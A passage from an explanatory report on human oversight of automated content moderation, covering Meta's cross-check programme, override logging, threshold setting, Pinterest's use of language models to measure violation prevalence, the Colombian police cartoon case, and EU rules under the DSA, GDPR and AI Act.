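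A platform should watch how often staff use emergency access. If they use it every other night, their ordinary powers are probably too narrow, or somebody is avoiding the normal approvals. Staff who never use it may be afraid to. An engineer who expects a reprimand for an honest mistake will wait for a manager, and the faulty rule will keep suspending people in the meantime.

### How cross-check favoured prominent users

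Cross-check worked well for the Pakistani news report, keeping it online while Meta's experts reviewed it. The programme also protected many people for reasons that had little to do with news. Under the version the Oversight Board examined in 2022, Meta normally left a listed account's apparent violation up until specialists had confirmed it. Membership had grown into the millions and included nearly anyone with a large following, according to BusinessLIVE's *Meta Oversight Board demands overhaul of VIP exemption* (2022).

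Meta's reasons for listing an account included how much the account spent or earned on Meta's services and how senior an executive would have to handle the consequences of a mistake. The company had a team to make sure that eligible government officials were on the list, but no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and human rights defenders who belonged on it. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the list.

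A post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews, including the one that first flagged it, and it stayed up if any later reviewer found no violation. The table shows how the number of reviews after the first flag would affect errors if each reviewer independently misjudged 10% of posts.

| Reviews after the flag | Harmful post stays up | Harmless post comes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
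| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |

Each added review protects harmless posts but also gives harmful ones another chance to stay up. Meta told the Board that, for cross-checked posts, it preferred mistakenly leaving up harmful posts to mistakenly removing harmless ones because of the "perception of censorship".

Reviews were also slow, taking more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest took 222 days, by which time most people would have seen the post. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent, and an internal Meta review found that people viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It acknowledged to the Board that it would normally have disabled the account,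 but it only removed the content.

In 2021 Meta began adding a second route to additional review, open to anyone's posts. Software ranked flagged posts by factors such as topic sensitivity, likely audience and the chance of a mistake, then queued the highest-ranked for another review. But the same regional teams had to review the listed accounts' posts first. When the teams ran out of time, a listed account's post stayed up, while an ordinary user's post came down after two to four days without the additional review. Reviewers found no violation in about 70% to 80% of the ordinary users' posts they did reach, so many of the posts that timed out probably didn't violate the rules either.

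The Oversight Board wanted Meta to keep special review, but recommended choosing accounts for the importance of what they post, separating them from business partners, and hiding severe violations while a review is under way. The last recommendation would have limited the damage in the Neymar case without denying anyone a careful decision. Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe content before the additional review and would look at further options. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage people to exploit the system. Meta consulted the Board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). Extending it would make it fairer only if Meta also added reviewers, because otherwise the queue would grow and more posts would time out.

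### What a log entry should contain

A record of each override lets a company find out whether it took effect and whether it was right. Here is a possible entry for the air-strike photograph:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 4471, appeal against removal |
| Policy | Graphic content, version 12 |
| Model | Image and caption classifier, version 8.3; removal threshold 0.90 |
| Evidence | Restricted link to the post; the photographer's appeal; 14 earlier posts from the same city |
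| Score | 0.91 |
| Machine decision | Remove and add one strike, 3 November, 09:14 |
| Human decision | Restore behind a warning screen and cancel the strike; this post only |
| Reason | Caption is sarcastic. The account condemned this air strike in another post the same morning. |
| Reviewer | R-208, appeals team; second approval not required |
| Time of human decision | 3 November, 15:40 |
| Confirmed effect | Post visible with warning screen, 15:41. Matching bank corrected, 15:43. Photographer told, 15:44. Strike still on account at 16:40, alert sent. |

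The last row records what happened to the account, so it shows that the strike is still there. Without that row, the entry would look normal. At Discord, a log that stopped at the reviewer's decision would have made thousands of overrides look successful.

The version numbers matter when somebody discovers a fault later. If version 8.3 of the classifier turns out to misread sarcasm, staff can search for everything it removed and look again, even after version 8.4 has replaced it. The machine's decision and the human's also need separate fields. If the second overwrites the first, nobody can tell afterwards that there was a disagreement. (Some laws require records of this sort, as a later section explains.)

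Someone who made an embarrassing decision may want to change the record. A log can discourage this by accepting only new entries, so that a correction appears alongside the original. Each entry can also include a cryptographic hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside body. The hashes don't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an override that nobody logged. To find missing entries, the company has to compare the log with the actual changes to accounts.

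Logs also create a privacy risk because they gather the most sensitive cases in one place. Mark's entry would have concerned medical photographs of his son. It's safer to store a restricted link to the evidence than a copy, and to record who opens it. Documents that users send with an appeal need the same care. The EFF has pointed out that users have little way to check independently how Discord's safeguards for age-check documents work in practice. Identifying the reviewer by a code such as R-208 protects them from angry users, but a few people should still be able to match the code to a name.

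Deleting the evidence quickly protects privacy but prevents anyone from reviewing the decision later. One compromise is to keep the short record for several years and the evidence only until the time for appeals has passed. The company could keep the evidence longer for serious cases and a small sample, but it would still have to protect the sample carefully.

The reason field is the most likely to become useless. A reviewer with hundreds of cases to finish will soon learn that "context" is accepted and enter it every time. A better form requires a fact, such as what the reviewer saw that the software had missed. The entry above mentions another post from the same morning, which a colleague can look up. If a reviewer gives the same reason in nearly every case, somebody should reread a few of those cases.

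If reviewers must write a reason to overrule the machine but can agree with a single click, they have another incentive to agree, in addition to those in the previous section. A company could ask for a reason for every override and for a random sample of agreements. For low-stakes cases, it could skip reasons for both.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 flags and overrule 20 of them. The software could be right 98% of the time, or the reviewers could be missing most of its mistakes.

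To tell the difference, the platform can plant test cases in the queue. It takes posts that independent experts have judged harmless, attaches realistic false flags and mixes them with the real work. If reviewers overturn only 30 of 100 planted errors, they catch about 30% of mistakes. The 20 overrides would then be about 30% of the real total:

wrong flags ≈ 20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67

About 47 of those wrong flags would still be in force after the review. The result changes a great deal with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch:

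| Planted errors overturned | Estimated wrong flags | Still in force after review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 60% | 33 | 13 |
| 30% | 67 | 47 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |

The estimate of 67 wrong flags assumes that reviewers examined all 1,000 flags, that they couldn't recognise the test cases and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. The last assumption often fails because the easiest errors to plant are obvious ones. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors but only 15% of the real ones, the true number of wrong flags is about 133. The estimate is also imprecise because the test had only 100 cases. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 22% to 40%, which corresponds to between 51 and 91 wrong flags.

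The calculation also assumes that all 20 overrides were correct. If reviewers overturn a share *c* of wrong flags and a share *d* of correct ones, then for *N* flags and *O* overrides

wrong flags ≈ (*O* − *d* × *N*) ÷ (*c* − *d*)

With *c* at 30%, a *d* of just 1% lowers the estimate from 67 to about 34. At 2%, mistaken overrides alone would account for all 20 overrides, and the software might have made no errors at all. The easiest remedy is to have experts recheck the 20 overrides. If they find that five were mistakes, the estimate becomes 15 ÷ 0.30, or 50.

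Meta used a similar figure to judge cross-check. This was the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that additional review found harmless. Meta told the Oversight Board that this was "the efficacy rate of the cross-check system" and that it wanted the rate to be high. For the listed accounts, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. A high rate could mean that cross-check was correctly clearing harmless posts, or that reviewers were lenient towards important customers. Tracking whether the final decisions were correct would distinguish the two, but the Board noted that Meta had not shown that it did this.

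Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Regularly planting test cases with known errors helps separate these explanations, and telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed gives them feedback that most of them lack. At $0.50 a review, 100 test cases cost $50. They should come from test accounts, or from old posts that the review screen cannot act on, so that a reviewer who misses a planted error doesn't ban a real person.

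Planted errors don't help detect violations that the software never flagged, so the platform still needs random samples of ordinary posts. If reviewers keep overriding the software to correct the same mistake, somebody should change the rule or the threshold.

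## Who sets the policy and the thresholds, and how are they corrected?

An engineer can change a threshold in seconds by editing one number. This seemingly technical edit determines how many innocent people the platform penalises for each violation it catches.

### Two thresholds on the same scores

Suppose a classifier scores a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break a rule. The platform removes every post that reaches the threshold, without human review. The scores in this invented example fall as follows:

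| Score | Violating posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 4,000 | 200 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Below 0.80 | 2,500 | 987,800 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the platform removes 4,000 violating posts and 200 harmless ones, or one harmless post for every 20 violations, and leaves 6,000 violations online. With a threshold of 0.80, it removes 7,500 violating posts and 2,200 harmless ones, or about one harmless post for every 3.4 violations.

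The classifier is equally good in both cases, so testing its accuracy can't show which threshold is better. That depends on how bad it is to remove a harmless post compared with missing a violation. The lower threshold may be right for phishing links, and the higher one for jokes about politicians. The escalation rule also needed somebody to decide how bad an error is.

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 3,500 more violations and removes 2,000 more harmless posts, or four harmless posts for every seven violations. That average makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because between 0.90 and 0.80 the platform removes one harmless post for each additional violation it catches. Anyone deciding whether to go as low as 0.80 should look at the second ratio.

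A score of 0.80 also doesn't mean an 80% chance of a violation, since half the posts just above it are harmless. Policy staff who approve a threshold of 0.80 may therefore misunderstand what they are approving. They could instead set a limit on errors, such as no more than one wrongful removal for every four correct ones in the lowest band of scores the system acts on. Engineers would then find the threshold that meets this limit, here 0.90. A new version of the classifier will spread its scores differently, so the same limit may then require a different threshold.

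The Oversight Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it sets the thresholds for ignoring a post, sending it to a human reviewer or removing it. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta called this recommendation complete. It listed updated web pages on how its models learn, how its review teams work and when accounts face restrictions, but mentioned no process for choosing the thresholds.

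### Testing a change before it takes effect

If the platform wants to lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, it should first test the change on a reference set, often called a gold set, of posts that experts have labelled under the current policy. At least two experts should label each post separately, because their disagreements often expose gaps in the policy. The posts must stay out of the training data, or the classifier may do well only because it was trained on their labels.

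A reference set needs many harmless posts. If a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On the earlier hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, that rate would produce roughly 30,000 false flags daily.

The next step is a trial, sometimes called shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live cases but takes no action. Staff read the cases where its decision differs from the current version's. Here the lower threshold would remove 2,500 more posts a day, and a sample of 200 should show that about a fifth of them are harmless. Because the new version doesn't actually remove anything, the trial can't show whether users would appeal or how spammers would adapt.

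The platform can then apply the change to a random 1% of accounts before extending it to the rest. At that stage, the lower threshold wrongly removes about five extra posts a day instead of 500. Staff can compare appeals from these accounts with appeals from everyone else. A large fault should show up quickly, but a subtle one could take weeks because there are only 25 extra removals a day.

Even a version that passes all these tests can drift, or become less accurate, when offenders change their vocabulary, a war fills the platform with new kinds of pictures, or a supplier updates its model. Staff can detect a change in the model by running the same reference set again, because the posts in it haven't changed. To find out whether people are posting different things, they need experts to label fresh random samples of live content. If the policy changes, staff also have to revise the old labels.

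If something goes wrong with a new version, the platform needs to roll back to the previous one. It should store each version's model, prompt, threshold and policy text together, since the old threshold may work badly with the new model. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling in the share of appeals that succeed, because people who have just launched something may otherwise keep waiting for more data. After a rollback, staff still have to restore the posts that the faulty version wrongly removed.

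### How Pinterest measures what it misses

Random sampling is expensive when violations are rare. If one view in a thousand goes to a violating post, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten such views. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has made daily measurements for over a year by having language models label the samples. They report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

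Their system selects posts with a probability based on the number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. This fills the sample with likely violations, so the calculation has to correct for it. If *p* is a post's chance of selection and its label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (views ÷ *p*)

If two posts have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be selected for the sample, that one counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With a typical 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

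Labelling errors are harder to deal with. If the model recognises a share *r* of violations and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless posts, then

measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, as long as the model still finds enough of the violations.

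Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with a single review by a trained professional who was not a policy expert. Experts supplied the correct answers. The table shows how each labeller differed from that single review, in percentage points, for two policy areas that Pinterest doesn't name. Higher F1 and lower false-positive rates are better.

| Labeller | F1, area A | False-positive rate, area A | F1, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
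|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.4 | −1.9 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three model labels | −1.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Combining three people's labels worked better than relying on one person, and combining three model labels came close to a single person's performance. Dobi and colleagues write that the best individual models did slightly worse than the single human review, but Gemini had a higher F1 than that review in both areas. Gemini also had the highest false-positive rate of the labellers in the table, so choosing a model by F1 would have selected the one most likely to overestimate how common a rare violation is.

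These error rates can't apply to ordinary posts. In area A, the three-model majority's false-positive rate was 2.7 points below the single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If people made that many mistakes on ordinary posts, false positives would far outnumber real violations at a prevalence of 0.1%. The test posts were presumably much harder than average. Pinterest also has people check a random part of each day's sample, which gives a better estimate of *r* and *f* for the posts that users see.

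Pinterest starts publishing a new measure internally only when the model's results are close enough to the majority result of three human reviews. The model must also pass a test on the reference set. Staff repeat this test with fresh posts after launch. When *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, Pinterest corrects the figure by solving the equation above for the true prevalence. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, staff label the same posts again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

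Pinterest also uses the labels only for measurement, so a wrong label slightly distorts an average but never removes anyone's post. The evidence therefore supports using language models to monitor a threshold, but has much less bearing on whether to let them enforce one. Outsiders can't check the results in detail because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential.

Prevalence is a risky target on its own, since a platform can nearly always lower it by removing more posts. A team with a goal for prevalence also needs a limit on wrongful removals. It has to measure wrongful removals separately by sampling removed posts, because those posts get no views and so aren't counted in prevalence.

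### The Colombian police cartoon

With a match bank, the choice of images can matter even more than the threshold. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment that imitated the National Police crest but showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. Meta translated part of the caption as "Baton and Kick".

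Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the comment because the cartoon matched one in an image bank for criminal organisations. A human reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). By then the comment had received three views and no reports. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

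The software removed the same cartoon wherever it found it. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, or 98%. But the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after the Board chose the case. Meta told the Board how many posts the software had removed but barred it from publishing the number, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

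Meta had safeguards against this kind of error. Its process for this type of bank required two reviewers to agree before an image was added, so either both were wrong or the check failed. The removals and successful appeals also set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the image. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image.

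Meta could have known that something was wrong after far fewer than 210 successful appeals. Even if 30% of appeals over a banked image normally succeeded, as with challenges under the DSA, ten in a row would succeed by chance only about six times in a million. A rule that paused matching after ten straight successful appeals would probably have stopped the removals early, though it would occasionally trigger an unnecessary review.

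Failing to add an image to a bank can also do harm. In 2024 the Oversight Board examined fake nude images of two public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had banked the image of the American because of press reports. The image of the Indian had received no press coverage, and Meta didn't add it until the Board asked. The Board pointed out that most victims who are private individuals will never have press coverage.

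### What Meta changed after the cartoon case

The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that prompt many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing mistaken entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that no single team could apply a uniform solution to all its banks. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses matching after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review the image.

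Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks in the form the Board wanted, arguing that the rates would mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. In the cartoon case, later steps corrected 210 mistakes, but only for people who appealed. The error rates would still have been useful if Meta had published the number of corrections beside them.

In November 2023, Meta declared the first recommendation complete after setting up a working group on the banks (Meta, 2023). The Board had asked what rates of appeal and successful appeal would trigger a review, but Meta's update does not give any.

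The time limit took longer. By the end of 2024, Meta had built a system to detect when a banked image was matching a large volume of harmless content. The system paused enforcement against the image while staff reviewed it, which they were expected to do within 36 hours. A year later, Meta added that if staff miss the deadline, enforcement against the image stops permanently. Meta then marked the recommendation complete, more than three years after the Board's decision, and shared the detailed guidance with the Board in confidence.

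The new default is an improvement for cases like the cartoon. In 2022, enforcement against the image continued when nobody answered an alert, whereas now it would end. But according to the latest description, a high volume of matches triggers the pause, and harmful material can spread quickly too. If a pause applied to a video like the one from Christchurch, a delay in review would let copies through, so Meta needs a different default for the most dangerous material. Meta doesn't say in its public description whether it has one. A trigger based only on volume could also miss a mistaken entry that affects a few dozen people.

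The Board has since asked for a similar system to catch mistakes involving symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations. Meta said it was still in the early stages of assessing that request.

### Who should have the authority?

Engineers often have the most practical control because they can change a threshold, see its effects and receive the first alert. But they have no special knowledge of whether a cartoon is legitimate criticism, or whether 500 more wrongful removals a day are acceptable. Policy staff are better placed to decide that, if they can see the likely results and not just a score. They should set the limit on wrongful removals, and engineers should be free to adjust the threshold within it. Each match bank also needs a named person who must answer its alerts.

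Both groups work for the company, which may care more about advertisers or angry governments than about a user in Colombia. An outside body can help. The Oversight Board found the cartoon error after hundreds of successful appeals had failed to expose it. Its ruling on the individual post was binding, but its wider recommendations are not. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company has committed to implement, or explore the feasibility of, 81% of the Board's 309 recommendations. One recommendation, from a 2021 case, was to prioritise human review of appeals that rely on an exception to a policy. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could do so.

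The Board can't make Meta collect evidence either. It asked the company to measure the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Meta declined in its report for late 2024, citing limited resources. Pinterest's lower costs make that a weaker reason now, although Meta would still have to label which group each post attacked.

Outsiders also need enough information to know what to ask. In its comment on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta had said little publicly about the bank. CDT couldn't tell whether the bank included entries from a database of terrorist content that several companies share. This matters because a mistake in a shared database could lead other companies to remove the same image. An auditor with confidential access could check for shared entries without publishing details that would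 help people evade the system.

Users may know things that the company and its auditors don't, especially about slang. Meta has begun asking outside organisations in high-risk countries which words belong on its lists of slurs, though its own staff make the final decision. A small forum can go further and let its members set the rules and the threshold. On a large platform, a vote could leave a minority with most of the wrongful removals, because people whose posts are never flagged have little reason to object to a strict threshold. Letting each user choose how much to hide works better for content that is merely unpleasant, such as gore, because a bad setting mainly affects the person who chose it.

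### When an edit to a prompt changes the policy

Retraining a classifier takes months, which gives many people a chance to question a new rule, but one person can edit a prompt in a minute. The earlier sample prompt had the model answer "unsure" if the purpose of an injury photograph was unclear. Suppose many people complain about gore during the first week of a war, and an engineer changes that instruction to "remove the image". The published policy still has an exception for news, but the system now removes photographs that it used to send to a reviewer.

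The engineer may see this edit as a way to shorten the queue, not as a new policy. A sensitivity test on old cases can show whether it changes the policy, but only if staff read the cases with new outcomes instead of just counting them. An edit that changes 40 of 5,000 cases affects only 0.8% of them, but if all 40 are war photographs, it may have removed much of the protection for news.

Pinterest requires expert review and a satisfactory result on the reference set before it changes a prompt, even though it doesn't use the resulting labels to remove posts. A prompt used to remove posts should meet at least that standard, and someone on the policy team who didn't write the edit should approve it. Switching to a different model should require the same approval, even if the prompt stays the same. In Pinterest's area A, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus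 4.6's, so switching between them could change enforcement more than many rewrites of the policy.

These checks take time, and a faulty prompt will keep removing posts while people discuss it. The engineer on duty should therefore have emergency access to restore the last approved version immediately. Any new wording written in an emergency should expire unless the policy team adopts it. If the team adopts it, the company should also update the published policy so that photographers can look up the current rule.

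## What human involvement does the law require?

Three European Union laws limit which decisions a company can leave to software. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers content moderation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions that seriously affect people. The AI Act covers systems used for purposes that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as hiring and policing. Britain has rewritten its version of the GDPR, and the United States has no general rule on human involvement.

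| Law | Decisions covered | Role for people | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Users' complaints about moderation | Supervise; software may not decide alone | Since February 2024 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Take part, or usually reconsider on request if an exception applies | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed high-risk uses | Monitor the system, with power to override or stop it | From December 2027 for most uses |
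| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same decisions as Article 22 | Reconsider on request | Since February 2026 |

None of these laws requires a platform to get a person's approval before removing an ordinary post. The DSA requires human involvement only after a user complains.

### What the photographer's notice must disclose

If software removed the air-strike photograph, Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to disclose that in its statement of reasons. The platform must also disclose whether software found the photograph. The same duty applies when the platform demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account, but not when it removes bulk commercial spam. The statement must also list the ways to challenge the decision. According to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, these are the platform's own appeals system, an independent dispute settlement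 body and the courts.

Article 17 requires platforms to disclose automation but doesn't limit it, so a platform could meet these requirements without employing any reviewers. The disclosure is also crude, because a notice that a person took part doesn't show whether that person read the caption or clicked "agree" after two seconds. Some notices may be wrong about whether a person took part at all, since Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions in late 2025 as fully automated.

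### Does every complaint need a person?

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. This right covers people whose posts a platform restricted and people who reported a post that the platform left up. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified people must supervise the platform's decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely "solely" on automated tools to make them.

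Pascal Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, treats this as a ban on leaving any complaint to software, and in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) he asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban. The wording supports his reading. The decisions are those a platform sends to individual users, and if nobody looked at a particular complaint, it is hard to see what the decision was based on other than automated means. The words about automated means would also add very little if supervising the software were enough.

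Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the opposite reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point out that a person can supervise work without doing each piece of it. They also rely on recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which calls for complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". They read this phrase as applying to the whole system, not to each complaint.

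Griffin and Stallman argue on practical grounds that having a person review every complaint would make moderation worse. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even the small share that users contest could overwhelm its staff. Overworked moderators would then approve whatever the software had decided. Griffin and Stallman also doubt that a hurried review by a badly paid worker does anything to protect a user's dignity. They would rather have a smaller, better-trained staff examine representative samples of decisions, work out why the software went wrong and correct it.

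They make an exception for people who lose all access to a platform. Those users should be able to appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange, with narrow exclusions such as spam and duplicate accounts. Mark, the father whom Google banned over medical photographs, needed that kind of exchange.

The argument from recital 58 is weak, because a recital can help explain an article but can't override it. The argument from volume is also weaker than YouTube's removal figures suggest. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025 by the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, or about 246,000 a day. By the earlier estimate, 4,700 people could decide almost that many at ten minutes each, and they would be spread across some of the richest companies in the world.

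Whether those people would improve the results depends on how often the software is right. Suppose it decides 100,000 complaints and, as in an earlier example, reviewers correct half of its mistakes but overturn 5% of its correct decisions. If the software is right 95% of the time, reviewing every decision raises wrong decisions from 5,000 to 7,250. Griffin and Stallman's approach would work better in that case. If the software is right only 61% of the time, the same reviewers cut wrong decisions from 39,000 to 22,550.

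The lower figure may be more accurate for a platform that runs the same software again on the same information. By Maynard's count, platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions, or 39%, so repeating the original answer would have been wrong in roughly that share of cases. This is only a rough guide, because people made some of the original decisions, some reversals may be mistakes, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total. A separate model that read the user's explanation might do much better.

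People who report illegal content seem to fare worse than people whose posts are removed. Arimont cites a test of how platforms handle reports, run by HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. HateAid's complaints against unfavourable decisions succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025, and some cases went more than 180 days without a decision. The figures come from one organisation's project, and they don't show whether software or people refused the complaints.

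Arimont's reading fits the text better, but it needn't lead to the rubber-stamping that Griffin and Stallman fear. Software could gather the user's earlier posts, sort the complaints and suggest an answer before a person decides. A platform could also have its experts study samples, since Article 20(6) doesn't prevent it from doing both.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

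The word "solely" seems to leave an easy way around the rule, which is to have an employee who nearly always follows the machine make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only general information and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

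The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted, the judges reasoned, the applicant would have no protection where it mattered, because SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company has to comply even if nobody objects.

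The ruling could affect platforms that buy scores from other companies. If a supplier rated accounts for fraud and a marketplace banned almost everyone above a certain score, the supplier might be making automated decisions under Article 22. The effect would also have to be serious enough, which probably covers disabling an account that someone earns a living from but not removing one holiday photograph.

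The judges did not say how closely a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. Agreement rates alone won't settle this, because they are as ambiguous as override rates. A company could better rebut the charge that the software really decides if it could show that its reviewers catch most planted errors.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed cases in which it deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic.

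In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X. X had quietly restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after its software wrongly linked one of his posts to child exploitation. The post shared criticism of a proposed EU law against child abuse material. The court found the effect significant enough for Article 22 because he used the account professionally. In a related case under the DSA, it ruled that X had not explained the restriction properly or given him a way to contact it that didn't rely solely on automated tools. An account restriction can therefore fall under both laws, even if the account stays open.

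### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules on oversight are more detailed than those in the DSA or the GDPR. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

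Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Suppliers and users generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The log entry suggested earlier for the air-strike photograph also includes the reviewer's reasons and confirmation that the override took effect, which Article 12 doesn't generally require.

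The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The logs must record who confirmed the match. This resembles the earlier suggestion that two people approve a permanent ban, but no such rule applies to bans from social media.

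In fact, most content moderation falls outside these articles, because the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) doesn't include it. The list does cover other kinds of policy enforcement:

| System | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Classifier that removes graphic posts | No |
| Software that watches for cheating in university exams | Yes |
| Model that helps decide whether to dismiss a worker | Yes |
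| Model that helps a public agency withdraw benefits | Yes |
| Model that detects payment fraud | Usually not |

A system must also count as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that not every automated decision-making system does, because the legal definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output. A short Cedar policy with hand-written conditions would probably fall outside that definition. The GDPR has no such limit, so Article 22 could still apply if a simple hand-written rule cut off somebody's benefits.

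### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. The part on AI became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change the text of Articles 12 and 14, but it postponed them less than a week before they were due to apply to the uses in Annex III. They now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

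Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a supplier puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027, the new duties won't apply to it until somebody significantly changes its design. The supplier can keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office could use an existing system for more than three years before Article 14 requires anyone to be able to override it, though Article 22 of the GDPR may protect claimants in the meantime.

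The regulation also softened a duty that does apply to content moderation. Companies that use any kind of AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The regulation also gives the Commission power to supervise AI built into very large platforms. This puts the DSA and much of the AI Act under one authority, but it doesn't make moderation software high-risk.

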